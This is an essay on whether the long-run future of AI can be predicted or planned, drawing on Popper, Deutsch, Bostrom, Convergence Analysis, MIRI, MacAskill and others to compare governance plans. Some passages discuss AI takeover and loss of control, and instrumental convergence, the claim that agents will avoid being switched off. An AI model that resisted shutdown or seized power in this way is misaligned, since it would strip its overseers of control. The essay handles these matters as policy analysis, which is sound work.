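David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, bases his view of progress on Popper's argument. He uses "prediction" only for conclusions that follow from good explanations, and calls claims to know what nobody can know yet "prophecy". In a passage quoted on the website noah's notes, Deutsch says that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome", when new knowledge will significantly affect what happens.

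The part about probability matters most for the end game. If Deutsch is right, nobody can replace the invented credences in the calculation about the pace of AI with sound ones, or find out the rates at which humanity approaches extinction and technological maturity. noah's notes points out that people in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power or the internet, so they had no probabilities to report, not even low ones. Deutsch's opponents are Bayesians, who hold that it is always rational to represent beliefs as probabilities, as Walker puts it when introducing an interview with Deutsch in *Against Bayesianism*.

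Giving up probabilities is difficult in practice, because a government that has to decide whether to pause AI development will act as if some outcomes were more likely than others, whether or not anyone writes down the numbers. Deutsch's story of a condemned prisoner gives some idea of how he would want the government to reason. The prisoner has won a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. In that time he may escape, persuade the king to change the law, or learn a conjuring trick that makes the horse seem to speak. *The Principle of Optimism*, a text on Deutsch's view of the case, concludes that if a new idea is going to save the prisoner, he cannot know it today, so he should not plan on the assumption that it will never exist.

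That is good advice against despair, and a fair answer to people who accept rule by machines because they see no other option. But the prisoner cannot count on the idea turning up. Popper's argument also gives no reason to expect the surprises to be pleasant. New knowledge can create dangers too, and in 1900 nobody had thought of nuclear weapons or nuclear power.

Deutsch also holds that progress is unbounded and need not end in either catastrophe or completion, in a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in The Marginalian (2011). This view may be compatible with the idea of technological maturity, despite the apparent conflict. Physics could limit what machines can do while mathematics, art and explanation continued to develop without end. A civilisation might then have nearly every possible capability and still be changing in the ways its members cared about most.

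### Testing the second premise

Popper found the second premise "convincing in itself", because if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will learn only tomorrow. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only because of how Popper defines future knowledge. A professor could tell a class that they will not know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they do not know. That reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, a definition cannot show that people will learn anything new, let alone anything that changes history.

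The essay accepts that they probably will, as almost anyone would. The objection therefore weakens Popper's claim of a strictly logical proof more than it weakens his conclusion. But it leaves him in an awkward position, because his evidence that knowledge will continue to shape history is the trend that it has done so increasingly in the past.

The step from the premises to the conclusion has a larger gap. Unpredictable knowledge makes an event unpredictable only if the knowledge could change the event. We can predict that the Moon will still be there in 2100 without knowing what astronomers will discover by then. Mises Wire adds that even if nobody can know all the important developments to come, somebody might know a few, and a Marxist could say that the fall of capitalism is one of them. The natural reply is that some future discovery might save capitalism. It therefore seems that anyone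 who says a feature of the future is settled has to give a reason why no discovery is likely to change it. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) also held that Popper's critique goes too far, and discussed how to study the long-run future in a way that evidence might refute.

A related debate is about whether social events are unpredictable in principle for reasons unrelated to discovery. Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, examines three arguments that they are and rejects them all as they stand. One draws on chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny initial differences grow into enormous ones. In November 1989 an East German spokesman improvised an answer at a press conference, and the Berlin Wall opened as a result. The case resembles MacIntyre's molehill, but Lohse points out that a striking story does not establish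 chaos in the mathematical sense. That would require suitable equations, good data over time and a way to decide whether the system is East Germany, both Germanies or the whole Cold War. Social scientists have no uncontroversial example of a social system that is chaotic in this sense.

Lohse also discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of household live on a grid, and each moves if too many of its neighbours are of the other type. Even mild preferences produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. Nobody can deduce this pattern from the rules, but a computer can run the model faster than real households move, which Lohse reasonably counts as prediction. Similarly, he says sociologists cannot tell what a company will do on a particular day, but they know enough stable patterns to say which developments are likely.

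Lohse's case for rough prediction does not address Popper's premise. It also relies on patterns from organisations that people have been able to study, and those patterns may be a poor guide to companies or states made up mostly of machines.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

How much anyone can foresee depends on what they are trying to predict. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, for example, gave a surprising answer to a precise question, using a method that nobody had known. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a proof that the proof-checking program Lean had verified, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

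The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle made of yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions. Each condition gives answers for three of the choices, at least one of which must hold, for example "A is yes, or B is no, or C is yes". The task is to find out whether any set of choices meets all the conditions. With *n* choices there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized around 2000 that every algorithm needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles, for some constant *c* above zero, so the number of steps still grows exponentially with *n*.

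Refuting this hypothesis requires an algorithm whose exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of *n*. As an illustration, if the exponent were the square root of *n*, a puzzle with 10,000 choices would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. If the hypothesis were true with *c* = 0.1, the same puzzle would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

Before October 2026, anyone who understood the hypothesis could predict that somebody would settle it one day, guess when, and predict which of the two possible answers was right. Fortnow explains that many results showing other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support. But people who thought it true made an ordinary mistake, since they knew what it would mean for the hypothesis to be false and judged this unlikely. Popper's argument does not show that their credences were worthless. Neither does one surprise, because things given a credence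 of 10% ought to happen one time in ten.

By contrast, no one could have described the algorithm fully enough to check without already having it, so MacIntyre's point about the wheel applies in full. Even so, some people could know about it before others. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), dates the core of its algorithm to 16 October, when an internal Claude model found it without human input. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. In those ten days, anyone at Anthropic who had checked the algorithm could have predicted with near certainty what complexity theorists were about to learn. Popper's premise is therefore safest when applied to humanity as a whole, including its machines.

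People can sometimes ask a question long before they have the concepts to answer it. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure to tell whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. No such procedure exists, but his contemporaries could not have proved this, because mathematicians had no exact definition of an algorithm until the 1930s. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970.

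Questions about the end game of AI differ in the same ways. People can already ask whether AI will outperform the best experts in every field, and they can assign a probability to each answer. The question of how developers could reliably make superintelligence do what they intend is more like the missing algorithm. There may also be questions about a society of people and machines that nobody can formulate today but that will seem obvious in 2100.

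### How the vocabulary of AI has changed

AI research has already undergone conceptual changes that affect the debate about its end. In 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, writers on the subject usually imagined a single agent with a goal. They described the goal with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and assumed that the agent would choose the action with the highest expected score. The standard fear was that programmers would write the wrong function and that the agent would then improve its own code until nobody could stop it.

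Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that this picture takes an idealised model of a human decision-maker and applies it to systems quite unlike minds. He proposed looking instead at how people produce AI systems and what those systems do. AI systems provide services by performing tasks, such as translating a text or designing a part. Developing new AI systems is also a task, so AI can automate it, and the technology can then improve faster and faster without any one program rewriting itself. On this account, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, including the service of creating new ones, and agents are one kind of product among many.

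So Drexler expected superintelligent abilities without necessarily expecting a superintelligent agent. He still warned that AI services could help malicious people, supply addictive products and make it easier to build dangerous agents.

The language models that followed fit neither picture well. Developers train a large network to predict text, train it further to follow instructions, and then let it use tools to carry out long tasks. One model can translate, write software and discuss an illness, so it is general, like the 2014 agent. Companies sell it as a service, as Drexler expected. But its behaviour depends heavily on the text it is given, so the same model can act as a patient tutor in one conversation and a ruthless negotiator in the next.

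Some older claims survived this change almost intact. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, never depended on a particular design. It still makes sense for language models, which developers can train towards helpful or harmful behaviour. The idea of self-improvement survived in a form closer to Drexler's. The automated AI research that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw does not require a program that rewrites itself.

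Another claim that now needs a qualification is instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Drexler objected that some goals give no such reason, and that not every intelligent system seeks goals in the relevant sense. For a language model, the claim applies only to the extent that the model pursues something consistently over a long task. Researchers have to test by experiment how far a model does this, whereas the older argument assumed it.

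The question of which utility function to write into a machine has lost most of its meaning, because a language model contains no line of code that states its final goal. People can still ask whether a model has goals and whether they are good, but it has no place to insert a perfect formula. Drexler's distinction between general agents and services has also become dated. He argued that general agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services provide, but companies now sell general agents as a service.

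Drexler's claim that competition gives people little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI needs no translation into new terms. Kulveit and colleagues argue nearly the opposite in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Both claims are about companies and governments, and people can test them without settling how AI systems work internally. A claim can still be false even if its meaning stays the same as the vocabulary changes.

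In these cases, claims about what AI can do, or about the incentives of people who use it, have lasted better than claims about how it works inside. These are only a handful of examples from about twelve years, but they give some support to Bostrom's habit of predicting capabilities without specifying the technology. They are also a reason to be cautious about forecasts for the next century that depend on what a language model is.

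### What the argument rules out

If we can't predict which discoveries lie ahead, we can't describe the end game in detail, but we may still be able to foresee some limits on it. How confident we can be in a limit depends on what it would take to overturn it. No discovery will overturn Turing's theorem about which programs eventually stop. Physical limits are a little less secure. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought it extremely unlikely that new discoveries would ever displace the fundamental laws of physics, yet relativity and quantum mechanics displaced them within a few decades. But the new theories kept the conservation of energy, and relativity added a speed limit that Newton's physics did not have, so it would be odd to plan on all such limits disappearing.

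Bostrom can call extinction an attractor state regardless of what people learn beforehand, because no human discovery can help once the last human has died. But the chance that humanity goes extinct depends on knowledge people do not yet have, about weapons and diseases as well as about how to control AI. Popper's argument therefore casts doubt on any precise estimate of the risk, without undermining the claim that extinction would be permanent if it happened.

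New concepts are most likely to upset predictions about who will govern. A European in 1500 who listed the possible forms of government might have thought of kings, popes, emperors and city councils, but probably not of mass political parties or a central bank that sets interest rates. A list today of "an elected government, a dictator or machines" may be incomplete in the same way. A list can cover every outcome if its categories are broad enough, such as "humans survive" and "humans die out". Adding detail makes the list more useful but also more likely to leave out what actually happens.

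This is a problem for planners as much as forecasters. Anyone choosing a detailed final state for humanity to aim at can choose only from states that people can now describe, and the best one may not be among them.

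## The view that we should choose a state to aim for and plan backwards

Most people who now propose to plan backwards aim at an intermediate state, for a reason Bostrom illustrates with chess. A perfect player would follow every line of play to the end of the game and then choose the first move of the best one. Chess has too many possible games for that, so a chess program looks perhaps a dozen moves ahead and scores each resulting position with an evaluation function, a simple formula that estimates how good a position is.

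A typical formula gives 1 point for a pawn and about 9 for a queen, subtracts the opponent's total, and adds something for a safe king, freedom of movement and control of the centre. These measures help because the program can count them now and players who have these advantages usually win later, though a player who is a queen ahead can still lose on the next move. Economists use a similar shortcut when they judge a policy by its effects on output, unemployment and inequality.

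In the 2014 talk, Bostrom looked for an evaluation function for the future of humanity. He began with a rule he calls Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He offered it only as a rule of thumb. It would be a bad guide if some futures were much worse than extinction, because it might then be right to accept a slightly higher risk of catastrophe to avoid them. It is also too abstract for most decisions. For example, an official deciding whether to fund a research grant cannot look up whether the grant would raise or lower the chance of an OK outcome.

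### Signposts

Bostrom therefore looked for "signposts", quantities that are easier to follow, such as the speed of progress in computer hardware. A good signpost has to be visible from afar, so that people can tell whether a particular action will increase or reduce it. They also need strong reasons to be sure of its sign, meaning whether more of it is better or worse. The sign of "expected value" is certain, because more is better by definition, but it is hardly visible. The number of people in the lecture room is easy to see and change, but nobody knows whether a fuller room is good for the long-run future.

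His own signposts were tentative. He thought slower progress in hardware would be better, because cheap computing power brings AI sooner and lets people build it with less understanding of what they are doing. He wanted faster progress on controlling AI and on biological ways to improve human intelligence. He also hoped the leading AI project would be years ahead of the next one, so it could slow down near the end and add safety measures without losing its lead.

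Bostrom left some things that most people consider good off the list. He found it very hard to tell whether faster economic growth is good for the long-run future. He was also unsure about preventing medium-sized disasters, since one might frighten people into building safeguards against a larger one. He imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. The main effect might be to speed up AI research very slightly, in which case the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation.

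The example is meant to be funny, but it illustrates a real difficulty with planning through intermediate goods. If the end game matters enormously, a tiny effect on it can outweigh everything that made an intermediate good attractive, and nobody can measure that effect.

Chess masters learned what a queen is worth from thousands of finished games, and programs can now learn it by playing millions of games against themselves. We have no comparable evidence for AI, because nobody has watched even one civilisation reach technological maturity. Bostrom uses argument alone to judge whether each of his signposts is positive or negative, and his own research group disagreed about some of these judgements.

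### Theories of victory

The chess champion José Raúl Capablanca advised players to study the endgame before everything else, because they can master it on its own. Computers have since solved all positions with seven pieces or fewer by working backwards from every possible checkmate. This was possible because the rules of chess define checkmate. Anyone who wants to plan backwards for AI first has to define what would count as winning.

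*AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), by Katzke and Bullock of the research group Convergence Analysis, opens with Capablanca's advice. They take the phrase "theory of victory" from warfare, where it means a description of the conditions for victory and a broad strategy for bringing them about. They define victory in AI governance as existential security, a state in which AI poses only a negligible risk of existential catastrophe, either permanently or until people have had time to plan their future carefully. They call this state an "endgame", although it is meant to be a safe position from which people can go on to choose something better.

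A target state must keep the risk negligible for a very long time without locking in a future that is dreadful or even mediocre. The strategy for reaching it has to be plausible, which excludes persuading every AI company to stop at once voluntarily. It also has to be something people can act on, which excludes hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier that might halt AI indefinitely. Finally, the whole plan should work across all the plausible scenarios, so it will probably consist of conditional instructions, such as one approach if AI is easy to control and another if it is hard.

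Convergence Analysis gives two reasons for working towards a state instead of just trying to avoid dangers. One is that it may be simpler. A beginner at chess can memorise dozens of opening traps, or learn one sound arrangement of pieces that avoids most of them. The other is that measures against one danger can make another worse. If a government moves all advanced AI into a single guarded laboratory, for example, criminals will find it harder to steal, but whoever runs the laboratory will have more power. People who list only dangers may not notice that their remedies conflict until they try to describe a world with all of them in place.

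### How little risk is little enough

A critic could reply that managing risk is a continual task that no society ever finishes. Convergence Analysis answers that existential risk is different, because any risk that stays above a negligible level will almost certainly lead to catastrophe if it lasts long enough. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

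With a constant yearly risk *r*, the average time until catastrophe is 1/*r* years. Convergence Analysis asks for several hundred or several thousand.

| Risk per year | Average time until catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 63% |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 1% |

The lower end of this standard seems too lenient. An average of 500 years before a catastrophe still means an 18% chance of one in each century, which few people would call negligible. That might be acceptable if humanity intended to stay in that state only briefly, but even 50 years would carry a risk of nearly 10%.

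The calculation also depends on the risk staying constant. If it started at 1% a year and then fell by a twentieth every year, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would be about 18%. So a society that keeps getting better at managing its risks may do well without ever reaching a state it could have named in advance. This is close to how Bostrom prefers to think about sustainability. He says we should try to get onto a path that people can follow indefinitely and that leads somewhere good, rather than try to reach a stable condition and stay there.

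Existential security is also hard to aim for in practice, because nobody can measure whether the yearly risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% or 0.01%, though the difference matters a great deal over a few centuries. It is more certain to be good than almost any other goal, but it is hard to recognize in advance, so people who aim for it need to describe a more concrete arrangement that would provide it.

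### Three candidates

Convergence Analysis describes three such arrangements and does not choose between them. The first is a moratorium, in which countries agree to indefinitely ban AI above some level of capability. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that humanity could get nearly all the benefits it really wants from AI below that level, and could still build superhuman systems later if it judged them safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting AI, says enforcement might require a worldwide limit on the computing power used for training, with no exceptions for armies, and a willingness to bomb illegal data centres.

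A moratorium is a good target state because people can lift it. But it would be hard to reach, because every government would have to give up a possible military advantage as well as medical and economic benefits, and trust the others to do so too.

The second candidate is an "AI leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign. This is a single well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with one, that has the power to stop anyone else from building dangerous systems. The first country or company to develop advanced AI might create it alone, or several might create it together. It would solve the problem of enforcement, but people might be unable to correct mistakes in its design. The economist Samuel Hammond has argued for a "bounded" leviathan that stays under human control, but malicious or foolish people could then capture it.

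According to Convergence Analysis, the leviathan is not worth the danger if the first advanced AI is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a leviathan. This test can give the wrong answer. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of having bad goals and will otherwise do its job, while a moratorium has a 20% chance of success. Under this test, the leviathan is not worth the danger, even though it has a 70% chance of success and the moratorium only 20%. The test should instead compare the chance that the AI has bad goals with the chance that the moratorium fails, which is 80%. Someone might still prefer the moratorium on these numbers, because people may have time to try something else if it fails, but probably would not after handing the world to an AI with bad goals.

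The third candidate is defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Governments and companies would use AI to advance defensive technology, such as secure software and protection against pandemics, faster than the means of attack. This candidate leaves the most options open, since it only postpones dangerous technologies until defences against them exist. But companies have little reason to develop defences first unless governments pay or compel them to, and it is often unclear beforehand whether a technology will mainly help attackers or defenders.

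### The nuclear comparison

Two of these ideas have precedents from the 1940s. Shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed an international authority that would control all uranium and have the sole right to make atomic bombs. He thought the United States could use its temporary superiority to impose disarmament on nearly everyone else. If this took one or two wars, he wrote, they "would be brief, and would soon end in decisive American victory."

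Albert Einstein wanted much the same end state but rejected this way of reaching it. He pointed out that no military leader had suggested Russia would surrender without a costly ground invasion. Even victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and commit America to generations of policing. He instead proposed a world federal government, which would begin without the Soviet bloc if necessary and keep the offer of membership open. Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, also called for world government at one point. The physicist Niels Bohr had tried to prevent an arms race even earlier. He interested President Roosevelt in an approach to the Soviet Union, but a disastrous meeting with Winston Churchill ended the attempt.

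None of these plans succeeded. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations, but the Soviet Union would not accept the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949. Since then, the world has relied on treaties that slow the spread of nuclear weapons and on deterrence, the fear that an attack would bring destruction in return. Convergence Analysis says deterrence does not provide existential security, because it works only as long as leaders behave fairly rationally.

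Critics of this approach can point out that nobody achieved a theory of victory for nuclear weapons, yet nobody has used the weapons in war since 1945. But we can't infer much from this record about how safe deterrence is. If it had carried a 1% risk of catastrophe every year since the Soviet test, there would still have been a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. If the yearly risk had been 0.1%, the chance would have been 93%, which is only about twice as high.

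A related criticism is that generals derive theories of victory from studying past wars, whereas nobody has won or lost a contest over superintelligence. This seems to me the most serious objection to the borrowed term. The nuclear case only partly answers it, because the two plans it supplies both failed. It can still help us find out why plans fail. Soviet spies at Los Alamos helped to shorten the American monopoly, and a monopoly on AI would be harder to keep, because a thief who copies a finished AI model needs only enough computers to run it, while a country that steals the design of a bomb must still spend years building factories.

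The two technologies differ in other ways too. A bomb has one use, whereas AI can help with almost anything, so people will be more reluctant to give it up. If superintelligence might pursue aims of its own, even a selfish government has a reason to hold back that it never had with the bomb. AI can also strengthen defences, while a nuclear weapon can only deter an attack, not stop one that has begun.

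### Newer plans and how they compare

People have since proposed many more plans. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares nine "strategic visions". According to BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a page from a course on AI safety, the report places each one by how far governments or companies are in control and how far AI development is concentrated in one place. It then rates each vision for feasibility and for three dangers: AI takeover, war, and the concentration of power.

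This comparison is most useful for choosing what to do before anyone has settled on a vision. Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all nine visions. Increasing America's lead over China is more doubtful, because it works against any vision that relies on an international balance of power. Convergence Analysis likewise suggests preferring measures that serve several theories of victory. Winter and Bullock (2026) take this further in *Radical Optionality*, where their main recommendation is to build government capacity.

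In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) do choose a state to aim for. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it by anything like current methods. They describe four ways governments could respond. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the legal and technical means to stop AI development, and later use them. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, in which governments mostly leave companies alone. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries deter one another from pulling ahead by threatening to sabotage any project that does.

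| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are Barnett and Scher's own ratings of the risks. They rate the halt at least as good as every alternative in every column, so it would still rank first for someone who thought loss of control was a fantasy and crossed out the first column. Someone who prefers an alternative has to dispute the ratings or appeal to something the table leaves out. It has no column for feasibility, unlike the comparison by Delaney and colleagues, and none for the benefits that people would go without during a halt. Barnett and Scher do list both as drawbacks, and they concede that a halt is "not a complete strategy", since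 it might last for decades and something must follow it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same four responses.

They are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some technologies, especially biological weapons, look much easier to attack with than to defend against. They also see no credible account of how the light-touch approach could stay stable, because governments will want more control over AI as it becomes militarily important.

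The best plan may depend on facts that are still unknown. Martin and colleagues (2024) find in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* that cooperative development works best if advanced AI is a long way off and fairly easy to align with human intentions. A moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, though they consider it the least achievable option. Seeking a national advantage becomes more viable between these extremes, particularly if other countries will not cooperate, but it creates the most danger itself. This is the kind of conditional plan that Convergence Analysis asks for. However, governments would have to start negotiating a moratorium years before they could find out whether they needed one.

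### Writing the plan out as a story

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, instead describes a single plan in great detail. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and they delay it from 2030 to 2040. They make AI research public so that each side can check what the other is doing and dozens of companies around the world can catch up. Each side also accepts that the other could destroy its AI computing facilities. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the underlying view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

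The six authors call this "Plan A" because it is a recommendation and not a prediction. They do not expect governments to adopt it, but they predict what would follow if governments did. These are conditional forecasts of the kind that Popper allowed, though they reach much further than he would have trusted. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

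The method is called "scenario scrutiny". The proponents of a policy try to write a detailed and believable story in which it succeeds. If they can't, or if the story contains consequences they had not mentioned, the policy is worse than it looked. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) complains that rival proposals stay abstract to fit many possible futures, which hides their difficulties and contradictions.

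He has a point, but detail can also mislead. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the whole story has a 35% chance of coming true, but a reader who finds every step reasonable may feel much more confident than that. A plan can survive some departures from the story, so it is useful to ask which ones would ruin it. In comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, readers suggested several. China could sign the agreement just to slow America down, then keep developing AI in secret. New kinds of hardware could make advanced AI so cheap to run that inspectors would have no large data centres to watch. One reader also thought the remedy, two governments monitoring all computing, was as frightening as superintelligence.

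### Viatopia

Theories of victory aim mostly at safety. MacAskill wants a target that also covers how good the future will be, without requiring anyone to know what the best future is. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The name means roughly "by way of this place". He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows that a good education will keep her options open, and to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to look around.

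MacAskill contrasts this with two other attitudes. The first is utopianism, the attempt to work out the ideal final society and aim for it. He thinks its record is bad, because from Plato's *Republic* onwards people have confidently described perfect societies that look horrible to later generations, and ours would probably look no better. This is similar to the difficulty that new concepts create for planners, but it adds that our values may be as limited as our imagination.

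The other attitude is protopianism, the futurist Kevin Kelly's word for much the same thing as Popper's piecemeal engineering. On this view, we solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without an overall picture. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour but thinks it will fail during the transition to superintelligence, when many enormous problems will arrive together. For instance, someone will have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. He thinks solving problems one by one either gives no answer or favours whichever option brings benefits sooner, though defenders of piecemeal reform dispute this.

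MacAskill describes viatopia by borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's societal primary goods are things that would help a society whatever future its members are aiming for. His examples are material abundance, scientific and technological capability, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. He adds conditions that would help a society steer, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time.

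One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe from disaster, then take the time to work out what the most flourishing society would be before doing anything irreversible. Viatopia is broader, because a society could be on track for an excellent future without setting aside such a period. Convergence Analysis also wants its target states to allow for a long reflection. The value of keeping options open depends partly on whether people would use the time well.

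### What viatopia has to assume

Markets might lead to a good outcome without anyone choosing a target, but economic theory offers only a weak guarantee of this. Under this approach, governments would prevent monopolies, including a monopoly on superintelligence, and tax companies for the harm they do to others. Everyone's choices would then determine the outcome. A theorem in economics shows that competitive markets without such flaws reach an outcome in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. A world in which one person owns everything and eight billion are miserable can meet that condition, since helping the eight billion would take something from the owner.

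A second theorem shows that, under further conditions, markets can reach any efficient outcome, including a fair one, if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. Somebody then has to decide how much to transfer and to whom, which requires a view about what society should look like. The transfer also has to happen while the people who would lose by it can still be made to pay. Markets may well be part of a viatopia, but we would still need to choose one.

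The comparison with chess also shows a gap in MacAskill's list of goods, which names the features of a good position but does not say how much each one matters. Abundance and technological capability favour speeding AI up, while low catastrophic risk probably favours slowing it down, so the list does not yet answer the question that he says protopianism cannot answer. A protopian could accept every item on it. MacAskill calls the list provisional and leaves a fuller account to later essays.

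Some of the goods might also prove harmful. A society becomes abundant through economic growth, and Bostrom was unsure whether growth helps. The ability to coordinate can prevent a war or keep a dictator in power. MacAskill also wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its institutions. If people get those institutions slightly wrong, stability will preserve the mistake, which is a mild form of the lock-in he hopes to avoid.

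Picking out an intermediate state may require already knowing something about the end. By definition, a society is a viatopia only if it is on track for a near-best future. Someone who has no idea what such a future is like, or how societies get there, cannot check whether a given society qualifies. In Bostrom's terms, the sign of viatopia is certain (we know it is good), but viatopia is not visible from afar. The list of societal primary goods makes it more visible, but we are less certain that each item on the list is good.

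The teenager and the travellers have more information than the comparison suggests. We know that education keeps options open because we have seen what happened to millions of educated people, and travellers climb because they know that hills give a view. No one has comparable experience of societies on their way to a near-best future.

The idea can still guide a planner who can't describe the best end state, provided she knows which conditions would rule out most of the good ones. Extinction would, on almost any view of what is valuable, and so would a permanent tyranny. People can judge this without knowing what art or government will be like in a thousand years. The case for keeping catastrophic risk very low is therefore strong, and the case for keeping power divided is fairly strong. The case for more technological capability, or for any particular way of running public debate, requires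 more knowledge of where those things lead.

### Ammann's sketch

Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, published a more concrete path in 2026, written with substantial help from one of Anthropic's Claude models. She calls it an early draft and not a full plan. She thinks a story of success is useful because people can reason backwards from it and use it to judge whether a proposal leads in roughly the right direction.

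Ammann is trying to avoid two opposite failures. In the first, one AI, company or government gets far enough ahead to impose its will on everyone. In the second, nobody dominates, but competition gradually forces everyone to give up whatever does not help them compete. The second failure includes the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Measures against either failure can cause the other, since a power strong enough to restrain competition may also be strong enough to dominate.

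She assumes that AI will keep improving fairly steadily overall, even if it jumps ahead on particular tasks, and that no one will dominate all the others for at least a handful of years. In early 2026 she saw at least three companies taking turns in the lead, with others close behind. She does not rule out a sudden leap in AI's abilities, and says her story may not help much if there is one.

The path begins with transaction costs, the economists' term for the trouble and expense of making a deal. People have to find out the facts, work out what they want, agree on terms and make sure everyone keeps to them. Suppose two towns would gain £10 million between them by sharing a reservoir, but these steps would cost £12 million, so they don't make the deal. If AI systems negotiating for them cut the cost to £3 million, the towns would make a net gain of £7 million.

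Ammann expects that people and AI systems will be able to form coalitions in which every member gains once agreements of this kind are easier to make. The members would spend part of the gain on defences, such as secure software, early detection of epidemics, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and part on things that make life worth living. As the coalition becomes stronger and richer, outsiders have more to gain by joining it and more to lose by attacking it, so each investment makes the next one easier. This requires sensors, secure hardware and other tools that let people verify what AI systems have done, because few would sign an agreement they could not check.

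Such deals start from what each person already has, so the rich will tend to gain most. Ammann gives the example of Alice, who has 2 units of wealth, and Bob, who has 1. If both double their wealth every year, Alice always has twice as much as Bob, but he is only a year behind her. That short lag is reassuring if people spend their wealth on living well, but less so if they spend it on influence over elections or armies, where the ratio matters. And if AI makes Bob's labour worthless, he may have little to offer in a deal.

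Powerful AI systems would also have to prefer joining the coalition to taking what they want. Ammann relies partly on training them well, and she thinks current methods can produce AI that is essentially aligned. She adds that they would gain a lot from trade, that attacking a well-defended coalition would take a lot of resources, and that the universe has so much matter and energy that fighting over the Earth would be a poor use of time. These reasons would matter little to an AI that could win quickly and with few resources, and she accepts that the plan would fail if anyone had a decisive advantage.

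The sketch therefore depends on defence being easier than attack. Ammann's best guess is that it is, but Barnett and Scher think attack is already easier in one important area, biological weapons. Ammann argues that people should act as if defence can win regardless, because there may not be much anyone can do if it cannot. But if attack is easier, a moratorium or a single enforcer might still work, and both would need preparation that her plan does not include. Someone who thinks there is even a 30% chance that attack is easier has reason to keep preparing for one of them.

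Much of the early work in her sketch does not depend on the rest of it. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences and making software more secure would be worth doing even if no large coalition ever formed. A government could begin both this year without taking a view on the end game.

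## The view that we should solve the problems at hand and adapt

Popper's piecemeal engineer doesn't need a plan for the end game. She pursues one goal at a time, looks for unwanted side effects and corrects them before going further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to testing a scientific theory. If a city raises bus fares and changes nothing else, it can find out within months whether people have started driving instead.

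A city that rebuilds its transport, housing and taxes together from one blueprint will struggle to trace a bad result to its cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper: Political Philosophy* sets out Popper's other reasons for expecting blueprints to fail. People never behave quite as the design requires, so the planners have to improvise, which Popper called "unplanned planning", or try to remake the people to fit the plan. Carrying out a blueprint also takes concentrated power. Rulers with that much power tend to silence their critics, and so stop hearing about their own mistakes.

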